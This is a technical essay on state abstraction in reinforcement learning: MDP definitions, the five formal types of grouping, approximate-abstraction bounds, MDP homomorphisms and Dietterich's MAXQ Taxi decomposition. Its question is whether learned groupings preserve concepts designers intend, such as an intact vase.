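# Whether learned state abstractions in reinforcement learning recover the concepts designers intend

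## State abstraction, and what it would mean to recover a concept

In reinforcement learning, a machine-learning system, called the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. A state abstraction is a rule that lets the agent treat different situations as the same. For example, a robot crossing a hall can ignore its distance from the left-hand wall if only its distance to the door affects its reward. Researchers write some abstractions by hand and let agents learn others, often using reward to determine which differences to keep. Designers set tasks with concepts such as "door", "hazard" or "someone else's property" in mind, and nothing guarantees that the learned groups of situations match these concepts. The match is most doubtful for differences that never affect the reward, since an agent trained to maximise reward has no evident need of them.

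### States, rewards and action values

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, and a set of actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ and earns a reward $R(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, gives later rewards less weight. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

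The value of a state under a policy $\pi$, written $V^\pi(s)$, is the total the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value, or Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and only then goes over to $\pi$. In the notation of a standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, under *Value of a Policy*, each defines the other:

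$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl(R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\bigr),\qquad V^\pi(s)=Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)).$$

An asterisk marks the values under the best possible policy, $V^*$ and $Q^*$.

We can apply the formula to a small grid from *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020). The grid has four columns and three rows, and one cell is a wall. Entering the top-right cell, (4,3), gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Entering the cell below it, (4,2), gives a reward of −1 and also ends the episode. All other moves give no reward, and the discount factor is 0.99. From (3,3), beside the goal, moving right gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so $Q^*$ is 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1. From (2,3), one cell further left, moving right gives no reward but leads to a state with value 1, so $Q^*$ is 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Moving left from (2,3) delays reaching the goal, so $Q^*$ is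 about 0.97.

In (3,2), the cell beside the trap, the best action is up, which leads to (3,3) and is also worth 0.99. Cells (2,3) and (3,2) therefore have the same value but different action values, since moving right is worth 0.99 in (2,3) and −1 in (3,2).

The agent starts with none of these numbers and has to estimate them from experience. As Abel points out, it is not even told that the cells form a grid. Q-learning, the best-known method, keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the pair just used part of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

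### Grouping states

Abel defines a state abstraction as a function $\phi$ that maps every state of the environment to an abstract state, and so sorts the states into groups. The agent receives only the current state's group, and it learns and chooses actions from that. His example is a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. Every cell in a row is equally far from the exit, and a step sideways wastes one move whether it takes the agent to the next cell or into a wall, so each of the four actions has the same $Q^*$ all along the row. An abstraction can keep the row and drop the sideways position without losing any reward. Formal types of abstraction differ in what must be equal before two states may merge, and this one requires equal $Q^*$ for every action.

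State abstraction leaves an agent with less to learn. In a hallway ten cells wide and a hundred long, an agent with four actions has 4,000 pairs of state and action to learn if it treats each cell as a state, but only 400 if it treats each row as one. This matters a great deal to an algorithm such as R-Max, which assumes that each pair yields the maximum reward until it has tried that pair a set number of times. *Randomized Value Functions via Posterior State-Abstraction Sampling* (2020) notes that many of the known results on how much experience an agent needs depend on the number of states. Abstraction also reduces the computation needed for planning. In *The Value of Abstraction*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2019) describe a hiker who plans a way back to camp in terms of being west of the river and crossing it. "West of the river" covers many exact positions, and the plan can ignore details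 such as the colour of individual trees.

Grouping also lets an agent apply what it has learned to states it has never visited. If the agent groups the ten cells of a row together and learns to go forward from one of them, it can do the same from the other nine. In another of Ho and colleagues' examples, a camper finds that the best catches come from stretches of river with a lot of vegetation, and looks for such stretches on a different river. *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control* (2020) presents a method that groups states by whether they call for similar behaviour across a set of training problems, then reuses the groups on new problems.

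However, the agent must act the same way in every state of a group. Suppose $\phi$ merges (2,3) and (3,2), the two grid-world cells that are each worth 0.99. If the agent moves right from both, it does well from the first and walks into the trap from the second. Abel measures the harm by comparing the value of the best policy overall with that of the best policy the groups allow, averaged over the states in which an episode can start. Every episode here starts in the bottom-left corner. From there the agent can reach the goal in five moves, the fewest possible, by going up the left side and along the top row, which avoids (3,2). By that measure the merger does no harm. But the agent can no longer distinguish the cell beside the trap from a harmless one, and it would walk into the trap if placed at (3,2).

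States can also be grouped by criteria other than reward. Ho and colleagues note that "west of the river" could emerge from the layout of the forest alone, because places on the west bank connect mostly with one another. Such groups remain useful when the reward changes, and they might match a human concept that grouping by reward would never produce. But many of the things designers care about have no natural boundary like the river.

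### From groups to distances

Explicit lists of groups of states suit small environments. *MICo* (2021), a paper on measuring the similarity of states, observes that an agent in a large environment cannot store a separate value for every state and action. The agent therefore has to learn a more compact description, usually with a neural network. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) describes the basic design as a series of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's activity and passes them through a non-linear function. The network's representation of a state is the pattern of activity in its internal layers when that state is the input. In practice this is a long list of numbers, which the later layers turn into action values or a choice of action.

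The representation thus does the job of $\phi$, except that it places states at varying distances from each other instead of sorting them into strict groups. A network seldom gives two different inputs exactly the same representation, so strict grouping would leave almost every state in a group of its own. The later layers usually treat two states nearly alike if their representations are close, but can treat them completely differently if their representations are far apart.

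Theorists have also softened the groups themselves. In *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control* the abstraction maps each state to a probability of belonging to each group, an idea that goes back to work by Singh and colleagues in 1995. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, extends this to actions, with ordinary hard groups as the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. To judge how much a merger would hurt, he uses a distance between pairs of state and action, which often takes the form

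$$d\bigl((s,a),(s',a')\bigr)=|r(s,a)-r(s',a')|+\gamma\,W\bigl(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s',a')\bigr).$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. In the second, $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution over next states into the other. Two different pairs can have distance zero, in which case no immediate or later reward distinguishes them.

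Rosas also proposes a rule for how fine the groups should be. The agent starts with coarse groups and refines them once its remaining learning error within those groups is smaller than the error caused by the grouping itself. In his tests on small tasks, agents performed close to optimally while discarding much of the information about states and actions. This is promising for efficiency, but less clearly so for finding human concepts inside the agent, because a rule like this gives the agent no reason to refine its groups to capture a difference that doesn't affect reward.

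### Intended concepts and three tests of recovery

An intended concept is a distinction that the designers want the agent to draw. It can be written as a function $c$ that labels every state, such as by marking each cell of the grid "beside the trap" or "not beside the trap". Since $c$ and $\phi$ sort the same states, one can compare them directly.

The reward may not contain everything the designers want, even if the "reward hypothesis" is true. Abel adopts this hypothesis, that all goals and purposes come down to maximising a sum of rewards, as a working assumption, and adds that it deserves a fuller philosophical treatment. It only says that some suitable reward exists, and the designers may have written down a different one. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a room with dishes in it, where one could group observations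 by the dishes' positions and how dirty they are, and ignore the wallpaper. Suppose a robot washes these dishes, and the designers want the plates with a blue rim on a separate shelf because they belong to a neighbour. If the reward is the same for every clean plate on any shelf, the blue rim is a reward-irrelevant distinction, because it doesn't change any reward the robot can obtain.

A concept is *expressible* if no group contains two states that the concept labels differently. Groups based only on location and dirt cannot express whose plate it is. The groups may be finer than the concept, so "the last five rows of the hallway" is expressible as a union of five groups, and an abstraction that merges no states can express every concept. In walking, a person would describe the next step as "advance the free leg" whichever leg is free, but Rosas points out that the command goes to the right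 leg when the left is planted and to the left leg when the right is planted. An abstraction that groups states only when each command has the same value in all of them must therefore separate these two situations. It can still express the human concept, but only as a union of two groups.

Almost any concept is expressible in this strict sense in a neural network, because nearly every state produces its own pattern of activations. A more informative test is whether the concept is *readable*, meaning that one can decode it from the agent's internal state. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from the frozen network's representation. They train the probe on some states and test it on others. A high score shows that the representation contains the information in a form simple enough for the probe to pick up.

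An expressible concept can still fail this test. Suppose a stairwell lamp has a switch at each end of the stairs and is on when exactly one switch is up. An internal state with one unit for each switch determines whether the lamp is on. But a linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the units' activities with a threshold, cannot classify all four combinations correctly. A more complex probe can, but it may be computing the concept itself. A probe result therefore depends on the kind of probe as well as on the network.

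A concept is *used* if the agent's behaviour depends on it in the way the designers intended. The dishwashing robot's camera picks up the blue rim, and its network may well carry the colour through several layers, where a probe would find it, while the robot still puts every plate on the same shelf. The concept is then readable but unused. However, an agent cannot act on a difference that its internal state has erased.

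An observer can also easily misjudge which concept a robot is using. If the neighbour's plates always stood to the left of the sink during training, a robot that sorts by side would look just like one that sorts by owner. To tell them apart, someone has to put one of the neighbour's blue-rimmed plates on the right and see where the robot puts it.

Training on reward pushes a network to represent the rim only if doing so helps the agent earn reward. The network may represent it anyway, by accident or because the rim is correlated with something useful. The gap between the learned abstraction and the designers' concepts may often be small if people's own concepts also track what affects reward. When an agent has learned from reward which states to group together, we therefore need to ask which of its designers' distinctions the groups can still express, which a probe can read from the network,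 and which the agent acts on.

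## What the mathematics guarantees and what it allows to be lost

Researchers studying state abstraction have mostly asked how many states an agent can merge into groups without earning less reward. Their definitions and theorems also determine which concepts the groups can express, which is one of the three tests of recovery. The theorems cannot show what a probe could read from a trained network, because they assume an agent that receives only the group containing the current state, while a network receives the full state.

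### Five types of grouping

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted existing abstractions into five types. The types differ in what must be equal before two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, may share a group. From finest to coarsest, they are:

1. **Bisimulation.** Every action brings the same expected immediate reward in both states and leads to each group with the same probability. For every action $a$ and every group $C$,
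$$R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a),\qquad \sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid s_2,a).$$
2. **Equal values under every policy.** $Q^\pi(s_1,a)=Q^\pi(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$ and every policy $\pi$.
3. **Q\*-irrelevance.** $Q^*(s_1,a)=Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$.
4. **Equal best action and value.** Some action $a^*$ is best in both states and is worth the same in both: $Q^*(s_1,a^*)=\max_a Q^*(s_1,a)=\max_a Q^*(s_2,a)=Q^*(s_2,a^*)$.
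5. **Equal best action.** Some action $a^*$ is best in both states, but its value may differ: $Q^*(s_i,a^*)=\max_a Q^*(s_i,a)$ for $i=1,2$.

Bisimulation also goes by the name "model-irrelevance", as the survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) notes.

Each condition implies the one below it. If two states are bisimilar, any action earns the same reward from both and leads to the same groups with the same probabilities. If the agent also acts the same way throughout each group, this repeats at every later step, so the expected total rewards are equal too. "Every policy" must therefore mean every policy that acts alike within a group. A policy that chose well in one member of a group and badly in another would give different values to the states leading to them, even if those states were bisimilar. Because action values agree within a group, a policy that acts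 alike within groups can be improved step by step until it is optimal without ever treating two members differently. Members of a group therefore have equal $Q^*$ values too. The last two implications are immediate.

An agent can use groups of states to plan, by building and solving a smaller MDP whose states are the groups, or it can run Q-learning with the group in place of the state. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates what the 2006 paper proved for each case. "Greedy" here means always taking the action with the highest estimated value.

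| Grouping | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | Gives an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Equal values under every policy | Gives an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q\*-irrelevance | Gives an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Equal best action and value | Gives an optimal policy | May not converge unless the agent's behaviour is fixed, but the greedy policy is optimal |
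| Equal best action | Can give a worse policy | Can converge to a worse policy |

The guarantee for Q\*-irrelevance follows from a short calculation. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, define the rewards and transitions of a group $G$ as averages over its members, with weights $w(s)$ that add up to 1. If we insert the true optimal values into the equation for the smaller MDP, we get

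$$\sum_{s\in G}w(s)\Bigl(R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Bigr)=\sum_{s\in G}w(s)\,Q^*(s,a).$$

All the $Q^*(s,a)$ on the right are equal, so any weighted average of them is that same number. The true values therefore solve the smaller MDP, and an action that is best for the group is best for each state in it.

When an abstraction merges states that share only their best action and its value, the other actions can have different values in different merged states. Q-learning's estimate for such an action then depends on which of those states the agent has visited recently. The estimate can keep drifting as the agent's behaviour changes, though it settles if the behaviour is fixed.

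Grouping states by best action alone fails because averaging can hide differences in value. Suppose a robot in a corridor can enter room A or room B. The best action in either room is to pick up a coin, which is worth 1 in A and 0.1 in B. Entering B also earns an immediate 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering A is worth 0.9 and entering B is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If the robot merges the rooms with equal weights, the group is worth 0.55. Entering A appears to be worth 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 and entering B 0.1 + 0.495 = 0.595, so the robot chooses B. The best policy, entering A and picking up the coin, is still possible with these groups, but planning with averaged values doesn't find it. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search, which looks for a good policy directly, may still work with such groups.

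Their example shows how the types differ in what they keep. A state in their grid world consists of two coordinates, X and Y, a colour and a counter. Raising the counter always reduces the reward by 1, whereas raising the colour reduces it by 1 plus the current colour's number. Neither action helps the agent. Q\*-irrelevance can still express the colour, along with X and Y, because the colour changes the value of the action that raises it, although it never affects what the agent should do. Grouping states by best action and its value needs only X and Y, and grouping by best action alone needs only X. Even bisimulation ignores the counter, since the counter affects no reward and no other part of the state.

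### When groups can express a concept

A concept $c$ is expressible if it is constant within every group or, equivalently, if there is a function $f$ with $c(s)=f(\phi(s))$ for every state $s$.

To prove this, suppose first that $f$ exists and two states share a group, so that $\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)$. Then $c(s_1)=f(\phi(s_1))=f(\phi(s_2))=c(s_2)$, so the two states have the same label. Conversely, suppose all states in each group have the same label, and let $f$ assign that label to the group. Then $f(\phi(s))=c(s)$ for every state $s$.

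Therefore, if even one group mixes two labels, no later processing of the groups can recover the concept. In the hallway described earlier, with 1,000 cells merged into 100 rows, there are $2^{1000}$ ways to label the cells "yes" or "no", but only $2^{100}$ of them give all the cells in each row the same label. The remaining labellings are mostly arbitrary patterns that no designer would want, but they include "on the left-hand side of the hall".

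According to the lemma, every Q\*-irrelevance abstraction can express a concept if and only if states with equal $Q^*$ for all actions always have the same label. The label must therefore be a function of the action values. "A state where the value of moving right is at most −1" meets this condition by definition. "A state where the neighbour's plate is in the sink" meets it only if the reward happens to make the neighbour's plates worth something different from the others.

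However, all five definitions permit merging without requiring it. Each requires certain quantities to be equal for states that share a group, but none requires states with equal quantities to share one. Leaving every state in its own group satisfies all five definitions and loses nothing. Thus, proving that an agent has a Q\*-irrelevance abstraction doesn't prove that it has lost anything. Loss is forced only in the coarsest grouping, where the agent has merged every pair the definition allows. Walsh and colleagues point out that several established methods, including methods based on $Q^*$, don't produce the coarsest grouping of their type.

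In some tasks, even the coarsest grouping may merge no states and so lose nothing. Abel and colleagues generated an MDP with 100 states and three actions, where each action leads to one of two randomly chosen states. No two states had identical $Q^*$ values, so exact grouping left all 100 separate. By contrast, in Upworld, a grid task much like the hallway, exact grouping reduces 40 states, arranged in 10 rows and 4 columns, to 10 groups.

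Bisimulation and Q\*-irrelevance each have only one coarsest grouping. A rule that requires only that grouped states share a best action may have several. Suppose that up is the only best action in state A, left is the only best action in state C, and both actions are best in state B. The agent can merge B with A or with C, but cannot merge all three, and the choice determines which concepts remain expressible.

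### The vase

For example, a robot might earn a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. At the start, the robot chooses between a two-step route and a three-step route, and it cannot turn back. A vase stands on the short route, and the robot's first step that way breaks it if it is still intact. The reward comes with the last step, so the short route is worth 0.9 and the long one is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

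The agent can start in one of two states, one with the vase intact and one with it already broken. The reward does not depend on the vase, so each route has the same value from both states. The coarsest Q\*-irrelevance abstraction therefore merges them, so "the vase is intact" cannot be expressed in the abstract state.

Bisimulation is the strictest of the five types, but it merges them too. We can check this by grouping all states by the robot's position and ignoring the vase. From either starting state, whichever route the robot takes, the first step earns no reward and leads to the same position, and hence to the same group. The same is true at each later position, up to the delivery, which always earns 1, so both conditions for bisimulation hold throughout. Bisimulation preserves everything that could affect reward, immediately or later, but the vase never affects it.

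Now suppose the designers add a penalty for breaking an intact vase. The robot receives this penalty on the first step of the short route. The table gives the value of each route for three penalty sizes.

| Penalty | Short route, vase intact | Short route, vase broken | Long route, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

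With a penalty of 0.5, the robot should take the long route if the vase is intact and the short route if it is broken, so no policy that treats the two starting states alike is best in both. Always taking the short route loses 0.41 when the vase is intact, and always taking the long route loses 0.09 when it is broken. None of the five types now allows merging the two states. If someone merged them anyway, the better route would depend on how often the vase starts intact. If it is intact in fewer than 18% of starts, the short route earns more on average, and the robot would break every intact vase.

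A penalty of 0.05 gives the starting states different $Q^*$ values, so every Q\*-irrelevance abstraction separates them and the concept is expressible there. But the short route is still best in both, since 0.85 is more than 0.81, so an optimal robot still breaks the vase. The penalty must be above 0.09 to change its behaviour. An abstraction can therefore separate the states the designers wanted separated even when the optimal policy takes the same action in both.

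Even with the penalty of 0.5, the coarsest grouping separates "intact" from "broken" only where the robot still has a choice to make. Once the robot has set off on the long route, it can no longer break the vase, so the state of the vase stops affecting reward and the grouping merges the two. The groups can represent "there is a vase that the robot could still break", but not "the vase is intact" in general. A robot with only these groups could avoid the vase and then be unable to report, at the customer's door, whether the vase was intact.

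Training on several tasks can also preserve the distinction. Walsh and colleagues propose an algorithm that solves a number of source tasks and keeps every state feature that matters in at least one of them. If the robot also had to put flowers in the vase, the abstraction would include whether the vase was intact. Walsh and colleagues warn that the chosen features may not be enough to find the best policy if there are few source tasks or the new task is unusual. Concepts can be lost for the same reason, because the algorithm drops any feature that matters in none of the source tasks.

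### Merging by coincidence

In the vase example, the robot can expect the same rewards from both states. Q\*-irrelevance can also merge states whose reward sequences differ but have the same discounted total. Suppose a courier robot is at a customer's door with a small parcel, and any action earns 0.9 and ends the episode. In another state it is one step away with a large parcel, and whatever it does earns nothing now and 1 on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, that later reward is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. All actions therefore have equal $Q^*$ in both states, and the coarsest grouping merges them. Since the robot's choices make no difference in either state, the values also agree under every policy. Bisimulation separates the states because their immediate rewards are 0.9 and 0.

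This merger does not reduce the robot's reward. With equal weights, the group's average immediate reward is 0.45 and its probability of leading to a state worth 1 is one half, so its value is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, which is correct. But the group does not show whether the robot is at the door or carrying a large parcel. It is also less useful for predicting what happens next, because whether the episode ends now depends on which of the two states the robot is in. The merged process is no longer Markov. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that near-optimal performance is sometimes guaranteed even so, and that dropping the Markov requirement allows an agent to merge significantly more states. This helps if the aim is a small model, but it is a problem for recovering concepts, because an agent can perform well with groups whose members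 have little in common.

A coincidence like this can disappear when the discount factor changes. If the factor is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.95 and Q\*-irrelevance no longer allows the merger. Whether the groups can express "at the door" therefore depends on the discount factor, which has nothing to do with doors. The vase merger, however, is allowed at any discount factor because the reward never depends on the vase.

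### Nearly equal values

Exact equality is rare in a complex task, so Abel and colleagues also studied groups whose members are only nearly alike. In their approximate version of Q\*-irrelevance, two states may share a group if $|Q^*(s_1,a)-Q^*(s_2,a)|\le\varepsilon$ for every action. They proved that if an agent plans with these groups and then follows the resulting policy $\pi_\phi$ in the original task, its loss from any state $s$ is bounded:

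$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi_\phi}(s)\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Averaging over a group can introduce an error of up to $\varepsilon$ at each time step, and the proof first bounds the discounted sum of these errors by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The agent may overrate the action it picks by that amount and underrate the best action by the same amount, so one choice can lose up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in value. It may make such a choice at every time step, so the total discounted loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

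With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the error in the group's value is at most 0.01, a single choice loses at most 0.02, and the total loss is at most 0.2. Abel and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can be worth more than 10. But the bound grows quickly with $\varepsilon$, and at $\varepsilon=0.05$ it reaches 10, so it no longer rules out any possible loss.

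Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. Abel and colleagues ran their experiments with a discount factor of 0.95, where the largest possible value is 20. In Taxi, a task in which the agent drives passengers to their destinations, the number of groups fell when $\varepsilon$ was between 0.02 and 0.025, but the policy lost no value. The bound at 0.02 already allows a loss of 16. Above 0.025, merging made the value fall sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute this to the task, since an agent that has lost the information it needs to reach the goal receives no reward. In the random MDP, where many policies are nearly optimal, value declined smoothly.

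They also proved a bound for approximate bisimulation, where immediate rewards and the probabilities of reaching each group may differ by up to $\varepsilon$. The bound is $2\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma(|S|-1))/(1-\gamma)^3$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. For 100 states and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, this is 180,200$\varepsilon$, much weaker than the 200$\varepsilon$ for approximate Q\*-irrelevance. Exact bisimulation is stricter than exact Q\*-irrelevance, but small errors in many transition probabilities can add up to a large difference in value.

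All these bounds limit lost reward, but none limits the mismatch between the groups and a concept. In the vase example without a penalty, $\varepsilon$ and the bound are both 0, yet the groups contain no information about the vase. Approximate grouping can even remove distinctions that affect the reward. If breaking the vase reduces the reward by 0.005 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent may merge "intact" with "broken" at the start. It loses no reward by doing so, because the short route is best in either case. *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) starts by observing that abstraction "inherently discards information", but the loss it aims to limit is again policy value. The bound is more informative about human concepts when someone has already listed the candidates, and *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman,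 Milani and Fang, 2026) uses it to choose which of them an agent should receive.

Near-equality also makes the groups less predictable. Suppose the only action is worth 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 in three states, with $\varepsilon=0.01$. The middle state can join either of the others, but the outer two are too far apart to share a group. Abel and colleagues built their groups by taking states one at a time and merging wherever the condition allowed. The result depended on the order of the states, so they randomised that order across trials. Two runs can therefore satisfy the same bound but produce groupings that can represent different concepts.

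### Mirror images and relabelled actions

All five types compare states action by action, under the actions' original names, so they miss the similarity between situations that differ only in direction. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) illustrates this with a two-by-two grid where the only reward is for reaching the goal, the top-right cell. The agent can reach it by moving up from the bottom-right cell or right from the top-left cell. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal from bottom left to top right swaps these two cells, and the task stays the same if we also swap "up" with "right" and "down" with "left".

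Bisimulation cannot merge the two cells, because moving up reaches the goal from one and hits a wall from the other. Even grouping cells by best action keeps them separate, since the best action is up in one and right in the other. A person might still describe both cells as "one step from the goal".

An MDP homomorphism allows the merger by relabelling actions as well as grouping states. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) credits the idea to Ravindran and Barto in 2001. In the notation of *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a homomorphism consists of a function $\sigma$ that maps each state to an abstract state and, for each state $s$, a function $\alpha_s$ that maps its actions to abstract actions. Rewards and transitions must agree after the mapping:

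$$\bar R(\sigma(s),\alpha_s(a))=R(s,a),\qquad \bar P(\bar s\mid\sigma(s),\alpha_s(a))=\sum_{s':\,\sigma(s')=\bar s}P(s'\mid s,a).$$

The bars mark the smaller MDP. As Rosas points out, bisimulation compares the same action in both states, whereas a homomorphism can match actions differently in different states. If every $\alpha_s$ leaves the actions unchanged, the two conditions reduce to those for bisimulation. Homomorphisms can therefore merge any states that bisimulation can, including the robot's intact-vase and broken-vase states.

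In the small grid, the top-left and bottom-right cells become one abstract state, which leaves three states instead of four. "Up" from the bottom right and "right" from the top left become one abstract action, "move to the goal". The reflection matches each of the original task's 16 state-action pairs with another, so the agent has only 8 values to learn. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* describes how the optimal values carry over and how to turn a policy for the smaller task into one for the original, which is called lifting. Where several original actions correspond to one abstract action, Ravindran and Barto's method splits that action's probability equally among them. From the bottom-left cell, for example, the agent would go up half the time and right half the time.

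Relabelling brings the groups closer to some human concepts. In the earlier walking example, if the body is symmetrical, the two situations can now share a group and "advance the free leg" becomes a single abstract action, but the groups then no longer show which leg is planted. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) gives CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole, as an example of mirror symmetry. If an agent merges each CartPole state with its reflection, its groups also cannot show whether the pole is leaning left or right.

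However, the correct action still depends on which way the pole is leaning. The abstract policy may choose "push towards the side the pole is leaning to", but the motor needs a command to go left or right. Lifting supplies this command through $\alpha_s$, which depends on the original state. The agent as a whole must therefore keep the direction somewhere, although the groups have lost it, and a probe might be able to read it from one layer of a network but not from another. We have to measure which of these equivalences a trained network shows, and Halvagal and colleagues found that it depends on the training objective. The state of the vase is different, because when the reward ignores it, the robot can choose every action correctly without storing it anywhere.

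## Experiments in small worlds where every grouping can be checked

In a task with a few hundred states, researchers can calculate the optimal value of every action in every state and list which states share a group. They can then determine exactly whether the groups can express a concept by comparing the two state by state. These agents usually keep their values in tables, so researchers cannot infer from the results how a large neural network would arrange the same states, or what a probe could read from it.

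### What a taxi can ignore

Dietterich (2008), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, worked out in detail which parts of the state an agent can ignore in the Taxi task. Dietterich first presented the method in 1998, and later experiments on abstraction reuse the task. A taxi moves around a five-by-five grid with four landmarks, Red, Green, Blue and Yellow. A passenger waits at one landmark and wants to go to one of the four. The state consists of the taxi's square, the passenger's location (a landmark or the taxi) and the destination, which gives 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. The agent can move in four directions, pick up the passenger or put the passenger down. The reward is −1 for each action, +20 for a delivery and −10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or put down. Rewards are not discounted.

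A driver on the way to collect a passenger can choose the next turn without knowing the destination. Under Q\*-irrelevance, however, the agent can seldom ignore the destination, because the action values count every move in the whole trip. If one destination is three moves further from the waiting passenger than another, every action is worth 3 less. If two destinations are equally far from the passenger, all the values agree and the coarsest grouping merges them. Before the pick-up, the groups therefore reflect the length of the trip but do not always distinguish between destinations.

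Dietterich's method, MAXQ, avoids this by dividing the task into subtasks, which a programmer has to name. In Taxi, Root is the whole task, Get collects the passenger, Put delivers the passenger, and Navigate drives to a given landmark. The value of choosing $a$ during subtask $i$ then splits into two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a)=V(a,s)+C(i,s,a).$$

$V$ is the reward the agent expects while $a$ runs, and $C$ is the reward it expects after $a$ finishes until subtask $i$ ends. The Get subtask ends at the pick-up, so its values exclude the trip that follows and no longer depend on the destination.

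Dietterich proved that the agent can safely store fewer values under any of five conditions:

1. A variable affects neither the rewards within a subtask nor how the other variables change. Navigate can ignore the passenger's location and destination.
2. A variable does not affect the expected immediate reward of a single action. Each move costs 1 from every square.
3. A variable does not affect the state in which a subtask ends. Get ends at the passenger's landmark wherever the taxi started.
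4. A subtask always completes the task above it, so there is nothing left to earn. Put always completes Root.
5. A subtask cannot run in certain states, so it needs no values there. Put cannot run while the passenger is waiting.

The third condition usually fails if the agent discounts later rewards, because the time Get takes depends on where the taxi starts. The table shows what remains in Taxi when all five apply.

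| Stored value | What it depends on | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward of the four moves | Nothing | 4 |
| Immediate reward of picking up and putting down | Whether the action is legal | 4 |
| Navigate: each move | Taxi's square, target landmark | 400 |
| Get: driving to the passenger | Passenger's location | 4 |
| Get: picking up | Taxi's square, passenger's location | 100 |
| Put: driving to the destination | Destination | 4 |
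| Put: putting down | Taxi's square, destination | 100 |
| Root: choosing Get | Passenger's location, destination | 16 |
| Root: choosing Put | Nothing | 0 |

With abstraction, the hierarchy needs 632 values in total, compared with 14,000 without it and 3,000 for ordinary Q-learning. A person would leave out most of the same information. The Get subtask cannot represent the destination, but Root still keeps it.

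Navigate's state abstraction leaves out whether the passenger is in the taxi. The taxi can find its way without this information, but a designer who wanted gentler driving with a passenger aboard would need it. Navigate also ignores changes of destination, which hurt performance in Dietterich's experiment, where moves went sideways 20% of the time and the passenger changed destination with probability 0.3 soon after the pick-up. With abstraction, MAXQ reached the best policy its hierarchy allows after about 40,000 steps, and ordinary Q-learning took roughly twice as long to reach that level. But Q-learning eventually did better, because the hierarchical agent was slow to respond when the passenger changed destination. Letting the agent reconsider its choice of subtask at every step removed this disadvantage.

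Under these conditions, a subtask sometimes cannot ignore a variable that seems irrelevant to it. Suppose the taxi burns one unit of fuel per move and receives −20 if it runs out before the delivery. Fuel should affect whether to visit the filling station, but not how to drive to a given landmark. But the reward for a move now depends on the fuel level, so Navigate can no longer ignore fuel under the first condition. Dietterich has the programmer split the reward by hand, assigning the −20 to Root and the ordinary penalty for moving to the moves. Navigate then matches the human idea of navigation, but only because a person decided which rewards belong to it.

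### Discovering irrelevant variables

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, let an agent learn a task first and then searched its values for variables it could have ignored. They call a set of variables $Y$ policy irrelevant at a state $s$ if a single action is optimal there whatever values $Y$ takes:

$$\exists a\;\forall s'\in[s]_Y\;\forall a'\quad Q^*(s',a)\ge Q^*(s',a').$$

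Here $[s]_Y$ contains $s$ and every state that differs from it only in $Y$. Jong and Stone use the same requirement as grouping by best action, the coarsest of the five formal types, but apply it separately to each part of the state space.

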